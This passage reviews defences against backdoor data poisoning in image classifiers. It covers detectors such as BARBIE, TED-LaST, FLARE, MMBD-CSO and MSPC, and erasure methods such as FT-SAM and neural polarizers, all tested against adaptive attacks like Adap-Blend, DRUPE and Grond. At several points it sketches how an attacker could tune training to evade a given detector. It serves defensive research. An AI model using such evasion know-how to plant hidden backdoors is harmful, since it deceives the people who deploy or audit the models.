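Newer detectors mostly catch Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, the two attacks that researchers usually test. Both attacks got past all four cluster-based detectors in Qi and colleagues' main test, but several newer detectors catch over 90% of the samples or models involved, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 12%. These detectors do less well when the attacker controls training and optimises for overlap directly, and their designers didn't test them on FTrojan, LADDER or WaveAttack.

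Each of these detectors measures something other than the distance between poisoned and clean groups. Some classify whole models and others classify single samples, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

### How strongly one representation dominates another

Zhang, Bai and colleagues, in *BARBIE*, presented at the NDSS conference in 2025, measure how easily one latent representation overrides another. They cut the network in two at a middle layer. The first part turns an image into a representation v, and the second part, f_c, turns v into a class. If v_b belongs to class b and v_k to class k, the relative competition score is

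RCS(b→k) = the smallest β for which f_c((1 − β)·v_b + β·v_k) = k

The score is the share of v_k that must be mixed into v_b before the answer changes from b to k. A high score means v_b is hard to override.

Suppose the representation is a single number, and f_c classifies anything below 0 as "stop" and anything above 0 as "speed limit". Clean stop signs are at −4 and clean speed-limit signs are at 4. Turning a clean speed-limit sign into "stop" requires mixing equal parts of the two, so β is 0.5. The table shows what happens when a poisoned stop sign, which the model classifies as "speed limit", is placed at different points.

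| Position of the poisoned sign | Share of a clean stop sign needed to restore "stop" |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

A strong trigger puts the sign at 12, where it is unusually hard to override. A weakened trigger might push it just over the boundary, to 1, where it is unusually easy to override. Both cases give scores that differ from the clean score of 0.5. But if the poisoned sign lands exactly where the clean ones are, its score is normal too, so complete overlap can still defeat RCS. RCS improves on clustering by ignoring variation that doesn't affect the predicted class, such as the lighting in the earlier Spectral Signatures example.

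Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks trained on CIFAR-10. The average score from the target class to the others was 0.65 with an ordinary patch trigger and 0.35 with Adap-Patch. The two averages they show for a benign model were 0.52 and 0.44.

Those measurements used poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't have. BARBIE gets round this by searching for representations directly, without any images. For each class k it uses gradient descent to find an "ordinary" representation, which minimises L(f_c(v), k), where L is the classification loss. It also finds an "isolated" one, which minimises

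L(f_c(v), k) − (α / (m − 1)) Σ L(f_c(v), j)

where m is the number of classes and the sum runs over every class j other than k. The second term rewards representations that make all the other classes unlikely. The ordinary representation of a target class mixes natural features with backdoor features, and the isolated one is meant to bring out the backdoor features. This matters a great deal in practice. On CIFAR-10, the average TPR was 41.31% with α = 0 and 96.78% with α = 0.5.

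BARBIE then computes the RCS for every pair of classes, using the isolated representation for b and the ordinary one for k. Ten classes give 90 scores. To these it adds each class's average scores in both directions, the differences between them, and statistics such as the spread and skewness of the whole set. (On two of the four main datasets, it also adjusts the ordinary representations slightly to even out odd scores in benign models.)

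The defender computes the same indicators for a collection of known benign models and takes the lowest and highest values of each as its normal range. Zhang and colleagues used 60 benign models per dataset. A new benign model has about a 3% chance (2 in 61) of falling outside the range of 60 others on any one indicator, and there are over a hundred indicators, so false alarms add up. BARBIE therefore widens each range, adding more for indicators that vary more among benign models. Without this widening, the false positive rate was 16–22%.

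The paper describes its method as data-free, which is a little generous. The defender needs no images, but someone has to train the benign models. With benign models trained on a different dataset, the average TPR fell to between 78.74% and 94.65%, depending on the pair of datasets, with FPRs from 0.86% to 6.53%.

The main tests covered more than 10,000 models, four datasets and 14 types of attack, counting variants separately. The 14 include two adaptive attacks, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, and Zhang and colleagues also tested two more of their own design. They report an average TPR of 99.98% against adaptive attacks, which matches the average of the 32 results for these four attacks on the main datasets. The FPRs were 2.29% on handwritten digits, 3.65% on CIFAR-10, 3.57% on Imagenette and 0.29% on German road signs. Each dataset's FPR is the same for every attack because the normal ranges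 depend only on benign models.

These are very good results, but Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch were built to defeat detectors that look for clusters of poisoned samples, which BARBIE doesn't do. ABS, a model detector from 2019, also caught 95.84% of Adap-Patch models and 87.36% of Adap-Blend models on CIFAR-10, although its threshold was tuned on known backdoored models. Neural Cleanse, tuned the same way, caught only 11.23% and 15.95%, respectively. ABS did much worse on larger datasets. On TinyImageNet it caught 0.60% of Adap-Blend models, while BARBIE caught all of them with a false positive rate of 5.47%.

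Zhang and colleagues' own attacks are more relevant because the attacker controls training. One penalises the squared difference between the representations of triggered images and clean images of the target class. BARBIE caught at least 99.69% of these models. The other spreads out the representations of triggered images so that the search is less likely to find a typical one. BARBIE caught every model trained this way.

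Neither attack targets the quantity that BARBIE measures. An attacker who controls training could add a penalty for abnormal RCS values. The CIFAR-10 scores suggest that this might work. An ordinary patch put the average RCS above the benign model's and Adap-Patch put it below, so some intermediate attack could bring it close to the benign value. The attack would also have to keep the other indicators in range, which may be hard. Until someone tries it, the 99.98% is evidence that BARBIE resists attacks designed against similar defences, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attack designed against BARBIE itself.

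Optimising directly for overlap seems to help an attacker even against BARBIE, a detector that doesn't use clusters. DRUPE attacks self-supervised encoders, which are networks that learn representations without labels and supply them to a separate classifier. It explicitly reduces a statistical distance between the distributions of poisoned and clean representations. BARBIE caught 74.44% of DRUPE models when the classifier identified house numbers and 85.98% when it identified road signs, with false positive rates just under 6%. On the same two tasks, it caught 97.78% and 98.99% of models attacked with BadEncoder, an earlier encoder attack that doesn't match the distributions.

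### How a sample moves through the layers

TED (topological evolution dynamics), a 2024 sample detector, follows each input through the network because a poisoned image may still resemble its original class in the early layers.

When the model classifies a query as a speed-limit sign, TED ranks a set of clean reference images at each layer by their distance from the query and records the rank of the nearest speed-limit sign. Over five layers, a genuine speed-limit sign might give the ranks 2, 1, 1, 1, 1. A poisoned stop sign might give 60, 45, 20, 3, 1, because its nearest neighbours in the early layers are other stop signs. TED trains an outlier detector on the lists for clean images and flags queries with unusual lists. It uses only the order of the distances, and it doesn't need the poisoned samples to form a group.

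*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why TED has difficulty detecting Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. TED's outlier detector learns from clean images of all classes together. Images from some classes naturally take a longer route through the network than others, so a poisoned sample that is unusual for its assigned class can still look normal for another. TED also gives every layer equal weight, so it can miss a small but persistent difference in a few informative layers.

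One of TED-LaST's two changes is to train a separate outlier detector for each class, so a query classed as a speed-limit sign is compared only with other images the model puts in that class. To show why this should help, Mo and colleagues add up the changes in position from one layer to the next. In the example above, the total is 1 for the genuine sign and 59 for the poisoned one. In their experiments, poisoned samples had higher totals than clean samples of the target class under every attack they plotted.

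The other change is to weight the layers. At each layer, TED-LaST links every reference image to its nearest neighbours and measures modularity, which is how much more often images of the same class are linked than chance would predict. The layer with the highest modularity for a class gets a weight of 1, the one with the lowest gets 0, and the rest fall in between.

Mo and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean samples per dataset. They report precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) and the F1 score, which combines precision with TPR. The rates below are calculated from these two scores.

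| Dataset | Attack | TED: TPR / FPR (%) | TED-LaST: TPR / FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 57.5 / 8.1 | 93.4 / 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 70.0 / 6.6 | 91.1 / 5.0 |
| German road signs | Adap-Blend | 95.8 / 5.0 | 97.3 / 3.9 |
| German road signs | Adap-Patch | 44.5 / 3.6 | 99.9 / 3.9 |

TED-LaST improves on TED by a large margin in three of the four cases. TED already worked well in the other, so the adaptive attacks don't defeat it in general. Both versions have a false positive rate high enough to be a problem in practice. If one query in 10,000 carried the Adap-Blend trigger, TED-LaST on CIFAR-10 would raise more than 600 false alarms for every triggered image it caught.

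TED-LaST needs access to the outputs of the model's layers and, in these tests, 200 clean, correctly labelled images per class. That comes to 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 8,600 for the road signs. This is quite a lot for a customer who downloaded a model because they lack data.

Mo and colleagues also designed stronger attacks that combine regularisation samples and an asymmetric trigger with several target classes, so the same trigger produces different answers depending on the image's original class or the trigger's strength. The most successful version on CIFAR-10 left out the regularisation samples. TED-LaST caught about 80% of its poisoned samples with a false positive rate of 7%, while TED caught about 44%. These attacks make the backdoor more complicated, but they don't try to make a poisoned sample's route through the layers look normal. An attacker who controls training could try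 that by penalising separation between poisoned and clean samples at every layer, though forcing early layers to treat stop signs as speed-limit signs would probably damage benign accuracy.

*FLARE* also uses every layer, but it cleans a training set instead of checking queries. The defender trains a network on the suspect data. For each image and each feature map (the output of one convolutional filter), FLARE selects the activation that is least probable given the map's usual mean and variance. It joins these values into one list per image, compresses the lists, and splits the dataset into two clusters by density. It flags the cluster that stays intact over the wider range of densities, on the reasoning that poisoned images share a trigger while clean ones vary. Because the deepest layers separate clean images by class, FLARE drops layers from the end until the clean images form one stable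 group.

FLARE needs no clean data. Against Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, it had a TPR of 92.10% and an FPR of 1.05%. But this test poisoned 10% of the training set (5,000 images), far more than the 150 payload samples that Qi and colleagues used. The FLARE paper also tests poisoning rates down to 2%, but only for attacks that don't try to reduce latent separation. The result is therefore weak evidence that FLARE catches Adap-Patch when the attack is used as its designers intended. The paper treats Adap-Patch as its worst case and presents no attack designed against FLARE itself.

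### What remains when a class's natural features are removed

Many model detectors, like Neural Cleanse, run a search for each class and report a backdoor if one class's result is far more extreme than the rest. A class with distinctive natural features can also give an extreme result, which may cause a false alarm or hide the real target.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) proposes that detectors search only in directions that a class's natural features don't use. It explains the idea with a linear classifier, which scores an input y for class k as w_k · y. For a clean class, w_k is a combination of that class's training examples, while for the target class it also includes a contribution from images with the trigger.

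For example, let a clean class have w = (5, 0, 0) and the target class have w = (0, 3, 2), where the 3 comes from natural features and the 2 from the trigger. The highest score that an input of length 1 can reach is the length of w, which is 5 for the clean class and √13, or about 3.6, for the target, so an ordinary detector would wrongly suspect the clean class. If the input must be at right angles to each class's own natural features, the highest score falls to 0 for the clean class and 2 for the target.

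In a deep network, the defender can't impose this condition exactly. The method first uses clean images to learn a mask for each class that picks out the features the model needs to recognise that class. It then adds a penalty to the detector's search whenever the input's features point in a similar direction to the masked features of clean images. Yang and colleagues added the penalty to several existing detectors. The best combination was MMBD-CSO, which adds it to MMBD, a detector that maximises the gap between one class's score and the next highest score.

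MMBD-CSO needs the finished model and, in the main tests, ten clean images per class. Yang and colleagues tested ten clean and ten backdoored models in each setting, with five runs on each model, and counted a detection only if the method identified the right target class. The false positive rate was 4% on CIFAR-10, 14% on road signs and 12% on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet. These are rough estimates because each setting had only ten clean models.

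Against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, MMBD-CSO was right in 98% of runs. The attack's success rate was 90.56%, compared with 76.5% in Qi and colleagues' main test, so the backdoor may have been stronger than usual and easier to find.

Yang and colleagues then designed the Adaptive-Blend-2 attack to violate the assumption that triggers and natural features are separate. The target class is "dog", and the trigger is a 16×16-pixel picture of a dog's face. Each poisoned image has a different 8×8 piece of the trigger blended into it. As the blending strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the similarity between the features of triggered images and those of clean dog images rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 found among clean dog images. The detection rate fell only from 100% to 90%, and at a strength of 0.8 the dog was clearly visible in the pictures.

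This attack is sensible to try, but it has no regularisation samples, which another experiment in the same paper suggests matter more. Yang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of CIFAR-10 with a patch meant to work only on images from one class. They then put the same patch on images from other classes and left those labels correct, much as TaCT does.

| Triggered images with correct labels (% of training set) | ASR (%) | Detected by MMBD-CSO (%) |
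|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.16 | 96 |
| 0.05 | 93.61 | 76 |
| 0.10 | 92.11 | 70 |
| 0.20 | 87.14 | 62 |
| 0.30 | 88.85 | 46 |

An attacker who controls no more than 0.4% of the training data can halve the detection rate with little loss in attack success rate (ASR). Adap-Blend was easy to detect even though it also uses correctly labelled samples, perhaps because its trigger has to work on every class. Yang and colleagues found that backdoors limited to one source class were generally harder to detect.

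Attacks that train for overlap are the hardest tests for the method. In the linear example, the method finds the part of the trigger's contribution that lies outside the target class's natural features, so it finds nothing if there is no such part. Against Tan and Shokri's attack, which trains the classifier to fool a discriminator, MMBD-CSO succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 0% for MMBD alone. Against DRUPE, it succeeded in 60%, compared with 4%. The penalty clearly helps, but MMBD-CSO still missed Tan and Shokri's backdoor in most runs.

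### Whether a prediction survives a disturbance

Scaled prediction consistency, an older approach, doesn't use latent space. It multiplies an image's pixel values by each whole number from 2 to 12 and counts how often the model's prediction stays the same. A backdoored model should keep predicting the target class for an image containing the trigger, while a clean image should become unrecognisable.

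In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) found two weaknesses in detecting backdoors by multiplying pixel values. Pixel values are capped at 255, so a trigger that raises a pixel from 100 to 120 disappears when the values are tripled, because both become 255. A clean image of a dark object may also stay recognisable, because its pixel values can increase several-fold before they reach the cap.

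The improved version, MSPC, subtracts a small constant from the image to delay the cut-off and uses a mask to multiply only the part likely to contain the trigger. It scores each of the eleven multiples +1 if the prediction stays the same and −1 if it changes, then averages the scores. If the prediction stays the same for eight of the eleven multiples, the average is (8 − 3)/11, or about 0.45. MSPC marks any image with an average above 0 as poisoned, so the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold.

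The mask depends on which images are poisoned, which the defender doesn't know yet, so MSPC alternates between finding the mask and identifying the poisoned images. It finds a small mask that keeps the predictions for the current suspects stable, then uses that mask to rescore every image and update the list of suspects. It needs the suspect training set and a network trained on it, but no clean images.

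When Adap-Blend poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10, MSPC had a true positive rate of 90.4% and a false positive rate of 12%. The original method did worse than guessing, with a true positive rate of 4.2% and a false positive rate of 18.2%. In a training set of 50,000 images, MSPC would remove about 136 of the 150 poisoned images, along with about 6,000 clean ones. Pal and colleagues retrained models after filtering out several other attacks but don't report results for Adap-Blend, so it's unclear whether the remaining 14 or so poisoned images would be enough to plant the backdoor.

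Pal and colleagues attacked their own method with full knowledge of the mask. They optimised a patch trigger to lower its MSPC score on an existing backdoored model, and the average score of triggered images fell from 0.99 to −0.72 while the ASR stayed at 100%. But when they poisoned a training set with the new trigger and trained a new model on it, MSPC detected the trigger with an AUROC of 0.95. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.3333 over three runs, which is impossible with that average and is probably a misprint. An attacker who can only poison data has to guess the mask that the defender's new network will produce.

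MSPC clearly fails against some attacks. Its AUROC was only 0.575 against DFST, an attack that works on deep features. In the FLARE paper's tests, it caught 55.12% of WaNet images on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate of 18.59%, whereas Pal and colleagues had reported that it caught 87.9% with a false positive rate of 11.3%.

Qi and several other designers of Adap-Blend introduced confusion training in 2023. It disturbs the model instead of the image by training the network further on clean images with random labels, so that the network unlearns its normal task. If the network still gives a suspect image its assigned label afterwards, it is probably relying on a trigger. The defender needs control of training and a small set of clean images.

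The *FLARE* paper compares FLARE with confusion training, but tests only FLARE against Adap-Patch. The most similar attack it tests confusion training on is WaNet, which also uses regularisation samples. Confusion training caught 98.38% of WaNet's poisoned images on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 2.40%. It caught none of the poisoned images from a clean-label attack, and only 4.14% of those from BadNets when the attack shifted every class's label to the next class. The paper argues that confusion training assumes a trigger is easier to learn than natural features, which isn't true when the target label depends on both the trigger and the original class.

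### Would they catch a frequency trigger?

There is little direct evidence, as the last column of the table shows.

| Detector | What the defender needs | Attack its designers built against it | Closest test to a frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARBIE | Finished model, known benign models | Representations pulled together or spread apart | None |
| TED-LaST | Finished model, 200 clean images per class | Several targets for one trigger | None among the adaptive attacks |
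| FLARE | Suspect training set, control of training | None | None |
| MMBD-CSO | Finished model, 10 clean images per class | Trigger made from target-class features | Chessboard and sine-wave patterns |
| MSPC | Suspect training set, control of training | Trigger optimised to lower its score | None |

BARBIE's tests do include "filter" attacks, but these use colour filters of the kind found in photo apps.

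A trigger's frequency shouldn't affect BARBIE much, because BARBIE doesn't use images. It would matter only if networks store a fine ripple differently from a patch. MSPC is more likely to struggle with FTrojan, because it relies on the trigger surviving when pixel values are multiplied, and FTrojan changes them by only a few brightness levels. MSPC did catch 99.9% of Blend images on CIFAR-10, so it can detect a trigger that covers the whole picture, but Blend's cartoon is far stronger than FTrojan's ripple.

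The chessboard results come closest to testing this. Yang and colleagues added a chessboard pattern to the whole image at a strength of 3 levels out of 255, similar to the Checkerboard attack but fainter. When the trigger worked on every class, MMBD and MMBD-CSO both detected it in all runs on CIFAR-10. MMBD detected it in only 10% of runs on road signs and 28% on TinyImageNet, while MMBD-CSO detected it in 48% on each. Both detectors always caught the sine-wave pattern, which was tested only on CIFAR-10. A faint regular pattern can therefore be easy to detect in one model and much harder to detect in another, even though these models weren't trained to make poisoned and clean samples overlap.

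## Do erasure defences remove these backdoors?

In published tests, at least one erasure defence has cut the attack success rate (ASR) of FTrojan, DUBA, Adap-Blend and WaveAttack to below 10%. But a defence that works on one attack often fails on another, and different papers can report opposite results for the same attack and defence. A low ASR also doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because some backdoors return after a little more training or a small change to the trigger.

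### Why a hidden backdoor can still show in the weights

A trigger that barely changes the pixels still has to change the model's answer, so hiding it in the image may make some weights more unusual.

Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how strongly each part of a network responds to a trigger. For channel k, which is the output of one filter and which researchers often call a neuron,

TACₖ = average over clean images x of ‖hₖ(x) − hₖ(T(x))‖

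where hₖ(x) is the channel's output and T adds the trigger. A channel with a high TAC probably contributes to the backdoor.

TAC also helps to explain what latent overlap can and can't hide. Suppose the latent representation has three neurons with these average activations:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean speed-limit sign | 0 | 6 | 0 |
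| Stop sign, ordinary trigger | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Stop sign, trigger with complete overlap | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The ordinary trigger has a TAC of 9 on neuron 3 and 0 on the others, so deleting neuron 3 disables the backdoor without damaging the model. With complete overlap, the TAC is 6 on both neurons that the normal task needs, and deleting either would damage the model. Overlap should therefore protect the backdoor somewhat from pruning at this layer. But earlier layers must still convert the trigger into the features of a speed-limit sign, and the channels that do this may stand out.

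Xu and Koffas deleted the channels with the highest TAC from models backdoored by ten existing attacks. For every attack, they found a threshold that removed the backdoor and kept benign accuracy high. This is good evidence that a fairly small set of channels carries these backdoors. The method isn't a usable defence, though, because computing TAC requires the trigger.

Channel-Lipschitz pruning (CLP) looks for large weights instead. For each channel, it computes an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. It then deletes any channel whose limit exceeds the layer's average by more than u standard deviations. If the average is 2.0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and u is 3, CLP deletes every channel with a limit above 3.5. It needs no images, but it finds only channels that stand out from the rest of their layer.

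FT-SAM changes the weights by further training on clean images. Plain fine-tuning does this too, but it has little effect on a neuron that is inactive on clean images, because the gradient for that neuron's incoming weights is zero. FT-SAM uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights θ that still work after a small disturbance ε:

minimise over θ the maximum of L(θ + ε), for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

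At each step, sharpness-aware fine-tuning moves the weights a short way in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. According to Xu and Koffas, this reduces the unusually large weights that existing attacks depend on.

### What happened to Adap-Blend

Xu and Koffas studied 12 existing attacks and 17 defences, using CIFAR-10, German road signs and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Some of the defences are detectors, which they used mainly to test their own attack. The main comparison on CIFAR-10 covers all 12 attacks and nine erasure defences. An attack counts as surviving a defence if its ASR stays above 60%.

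The table gives their results for WaNet, Blend and Adap-Blend. Only Adap-Blend was designed for latent overlap.

| Defence | Method | WaNet ASR (%) | Blend ASR (%) | Adap-Blend ASR (%) | Adap-Blend BA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.37 | 100 | 99.67 | 92.74 |
| Fine-Pruning | Deletes inactive neurons, then fine-tunes | 4.60 | 99.99 | 95.50 | 92.06 |
| ANP | Deletes neurons sensitive to noise in the weights | 0.49 | 0.33 | 67.73 | 86.48 |
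| CLP | Deletes channels that can amplify strongly | 2.12 | 0.54 | 99.62 | 92.49 |
| RNP | Unlearns and recovers the normal task to find neurons to delete | 3.17 | 57.98 | 1.56 | 78.63 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Trains further on clean images | 0.99 | 99.61 | 98.73 | 92.42 |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes with disturbed weights | 1.03 | 1.73 | 22.40 | 91.23 |
| I-BAU | Fine-tunes on images altered to mislead the model | 0.81 | 8.84 | 37.31 | 85.38 |
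| FST | Fine-tunes while pushing features away from the old ones | 0.04 | 100 | 1.19 | 90.91 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | Reconstructs a trigger, then unlearns it | 4.89 | 100 | 7.09 | 89.17 |

All nine defences, including plain fine-tuning, removed nearly all of WaNet's effect. Adap-Blend remained effective after four of them. RNP suppressed Adap-Blend but lowered benign accuracy (BA) by 14 points, which many users would find unacceptable. FST suppressed it about as well and lowered BA by less than two points.

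ANP and CLP nearly eliminated Blend but left Adap-Blend above the threshold, as we'd expect if overlap makes backdoor neurons harder to separate from normal ones. But FST and BTI-DBF(U) nearly eliminated Adap-Blend and had no effect on Blend, so the adaptive design seems to have made the backdoor easier for these two defences to remove. However, the attacks poisoned 5% of the training set, far more than the 0.3% for which Qi and colleagues designed Adap-Blend, so its poisoned samples may have overlapped less with clean ones than intended.

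Attacks that control training didn't necessarily do better. SSDT adds terms to the training objective that obscure the difference between triggered and normal samples, but each of the nine defences cut its ASR on CIFAR-10 to 3.3% or less.

Xu and Koffas also tested confusion training, which filters the training set, against Adap-Patch. The defence's recall, or true-positive rate, varied with the amount of poison.

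| Poisoning rate (%) | Poisoned images caught | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,808 of 2,500 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 1,088 of 1,250 | 87.0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 494 of 500 | 98.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 160 of 250 | 64.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 86 of 150 | 57.3 | 7.7 |

At the lowest rate, confusion training missed 64 poisoned images and removed more than 3,800 clean ones. The attack had an ASR of 100% with 150 poisoned images, and the 64 remaining images might still be enough to plant a weaker backdoor.

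### Could a defender choose the right defence in advance?

Xu and Koffas conclude that on CIFAR-10 each of the 12 attacks fails against at least one defence. But a defender doesn't know which attack they face, and without the trigger they can't measure the ASR to see whether a defence has worked.

On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed above 60% in 24 of the 108 attack-defence pairings. These included seven attacks against Fine-Pruning, five against plain fine-tuning and four against BTI-DBF(U). Only FT-SAM kept the ASR below 60% for all 12 attacks, and its highest was 23.98%.

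That didn't hold for the larger images of ImageNet, where the tests covered eight of the attacks and three of the defences. FT-SAM left three attacks above the threshold. SSDT, which had failed completely on CIFAR-10, kept an ASR of 76.00%. AdvDoor, whose trigger is a small change optimised to mislead a network, survived all three defences, with an ASR of 98.90% after FT-SAM, 61.31% after I-BAU and 100% after CLP. Even WaNet kept an ASR of 99.78% after CLP. The ImageNet tests didn't include Adap-Blend.

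The 60% threshold also favours defenders. Blend's 57.98% success rate after RNP counts as a failed attack, but an attacker who can fool a road-sign classifier more than half the time may still be a threat.

Two later papers each present a new erasure defence and test some of the same pairings: *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025). The table gives the ASR after each defence.

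| Defence | Attack and dataset | Xu and Koffas (%) | Zhu, Wei and colleagues (%) | Iwahana and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 71.71 | 0.84 | 100 |
| Fine-Pruning | Adap-Blend, CIFAR-10 | 95.50 | 5.30 | – |
| ANP | Blend, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 47.14 | 91.12 |
| FST | Blend, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.80 | 36.19 |
| FT-SAM | BadNets, road signs | 0.48 | 0.17 | 100 |

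Some of these very large differences may come from the set-up, since the first paper poisoned 5% of the data and the other two poisoned 10%, and the papers gave some defences different amounts of clean data. The FT-SAM row is harder to explain, because both later papers report taking its settings from BackdoorBench, a shared library of attacks and defences, and both gave it 5% of the training data. The trigger may be the cause, since Iwahana and colleagues used a small picture of a sunflower for BadNets. If changing the patch can turn the best defence from near-perfect to useless, a defender can't put much trust in any single result.

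An attacker can also plan for these defences. Xu and Koffas built Grond, a supply-chain attack meant to be stealthy in the image, the activations and the weights at once. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, its ASR averaged 91.71% after the four pruning defences and 93.44% after the five based on fine-tuning. FT-SAM did best, but still left an ASR of 80.07%. None of five model detectors flagged more than 5 of 20 Grond models at any poisoning rate tested. These results come from the attack's designers, and the defences all predate it, so a defence designed to counter Grond may do better. Still, Grond shows that a backdoor need not leave obvious traces in the weights.

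### Erasing frequency triggers

None of the 12 existing attacks hides its trigger in chosen frequencies. Zhu, Wei and colleagues partly fill this gap by testing FTrojan and the smooth low-frequency trigger from 2021.

The neural polarizer defence adds one small linear layer to the backdoored network and leaves the existing weights unchanged. The layer is meant to filter out the trigger's features and let the rest through. The defender doesn't know the trigger, so they train the layer on a substitute. For each class c, they search for the small change to a clean image that most strongly pushes the network towards classifying it as c, then train the layer so that the network still gives the altered image its correct label.

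At test time, the backdoored network first classifies the image. If the image carries a trigger, the network will predict the target class. The defence then runs the image through the network again, with the layer set to block changes towards the predicted class. In the simplest version, each class has its own layer. The version with the best overall results, a-CNPD, has one layer that adjusts to the class.

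The table gives the ASR on German road signs, with 10% of the training data poisoned and 5% of the clean data available to the defender.

| Defence | FTrojan (%) | Low-frequency trigger (%) | Adap-Blend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99.58 | 79.31 |
| Fine-Pruning | 99.99 | 69.19 | 0.42 |
| NAD | 0.01 | 79.76 | 45.76 |
| Neural Cleanse, then unlearning | 100 | 0.05 | 93.29 |
| ANP | 0.00 | 89.00 | 64.08 |
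| EP, another pruning method | 0.00 | 99.15 | 84.60 |
| I-BAU | 0.32 | 7.43 | 10.05 |
| FT-SAM | 0.00 | 2.55 | 9.81 |
| FST | 0.01 | 1.82 | 0.00 |
| SAU | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| a-CNPD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hiding a trigger in the frequency spectrum gave little protection against the better fine-tuning methods. FT-SAM, FST and SAU (which unlearns image changes that mislead both the old and new models) nearly eliminated all three backdoors while lowering benign accuracy by less than two points. The FTrojan paper reported that NAD hardly changed the attack's ASR, but here NAD reduced it to 0.01%.

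Pruning with ANP and EP removed FTrojan completely but left most of the low-frequency backdoor. This may be because the neurons that respond to a smooth trigger also respond to the smooth shading in ordinary pictures, so pruning can't isolate them. The result was similar on CIFAR-10, where the low-frequency trigger still had an ASR of 97.69% after ANP. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 6.43% and SAU reduced it to 2.49%, but SAU also lowered benign accuracy from 93.01% to 72.68%.

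a-CNPD had the best results, though its designers ran the tests and none of the ten attacks was built against it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues also prove that training the layer minimises an upper limit on the backdoor's success. The proof requires the trigger to be no larger than the changes used in training, whose size (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) is at most 3 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a PSNR of 40.9 dB gives FTrojan's trigger a size of about 0.5, well inside the limit. Blend's cartoon, at the 20.4 dB measured in the WaveAttack paper, has a size of about 5.3. The defence worked on Blend anyway, with an ASR of 0.07%, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

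### Preventing the backdoor with a decoy

A victim who trains the model can also try to stop the backdoor from forming. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a short side branch that runs from the input straight to the final classifier. A trigger is usually simpler and more consistent than natural features, so the short branch learns it faster than the main network. After training, the victim deletes the branch, which should remove most of the backdoor. The method requires no separate set of clean images.

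The difficulty is keeping the two kinds of knowledge apart. During training, the model's answer is a weighted average of the two branches, and the main network's weight is

w = E_main / (E_main + E_short)

where E is the entropy of each branch's prediction. The less certain branch gets more weight, which lets the main network learn easy clean images that the short branch has already picked up. On its own, this would also teach it the trigger. Zhu, Wang and colleagues therefore add four terms to the training objective, which push the branches towards different features and answers and hold the short branch to what it learned first. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR was 90.79% without these terms and 0.48% with them.

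Their tests include one frequency attack, DUBA.

| Dataset and network | BA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.72 → 91.18 | 95.86 → 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 93.08 → 91.34 | 96.70 → 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.33 → 71.72 | 95.19 → 0.04 |
| Road signs, WRN-16-1 | 96.84 → 95.87 | 98.64 → 0.38 |

V&B, an earlier defence, did better in the first of these tests, with an ASR of 0.01% and a benign accuracy of 94.27%. Fine-Pruning left DUBA's ASR between 10% and 21% in the three tests that used ResNet-18 or WRN-16-1.

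Zhu, Wang and colleagues also designed an attack to make poisoned and benign features hard to tell apart. The attacker trains their own network and adjusts each poisoned image so that its features stay close to those of the clean version. The defence cut the attack success rate from 80.84% to 1.90%, while benign accuracy rose from 75.58% to 90.03%.

This result is weaker evidence about latent overlap than it might seem. The attack keeps a poisoned stop sign close to other stop signs in latent space, whereas overlap usually means placing it among genuine speed-limit signs. The explanation offered for the low ASR is that this kind of stealth transfers poorly to a network trained without the attacker's objective. If so, the backdoor might have been weak in a newly trained network even without the decoy. Training an undefended network on the same poisoned images would separate the decoy's effect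 from that of poor transfer.

Backdoors that use regularisation samples may be harder for the defence to remove. WaNet and the Dynamic attack both use something similar. With the standard two-block branch, their ASRs were 1.33% and 1.06%. With one block, three blocks, or two blocks without the attention mechanism that highlights parts of the image, WaNet's ASR was at least 80% and Dynamic's at least 65%. Adap-Blend also relies on regularisation samples, but the paper's main tests, which cover ten attacks, don't include it.

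### Reconstructing the trigger's effect

Iwahana and colleagues try to estimate TAC without the trigger. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s that, added to the latent representation of any clean image, would make the model answer k:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j

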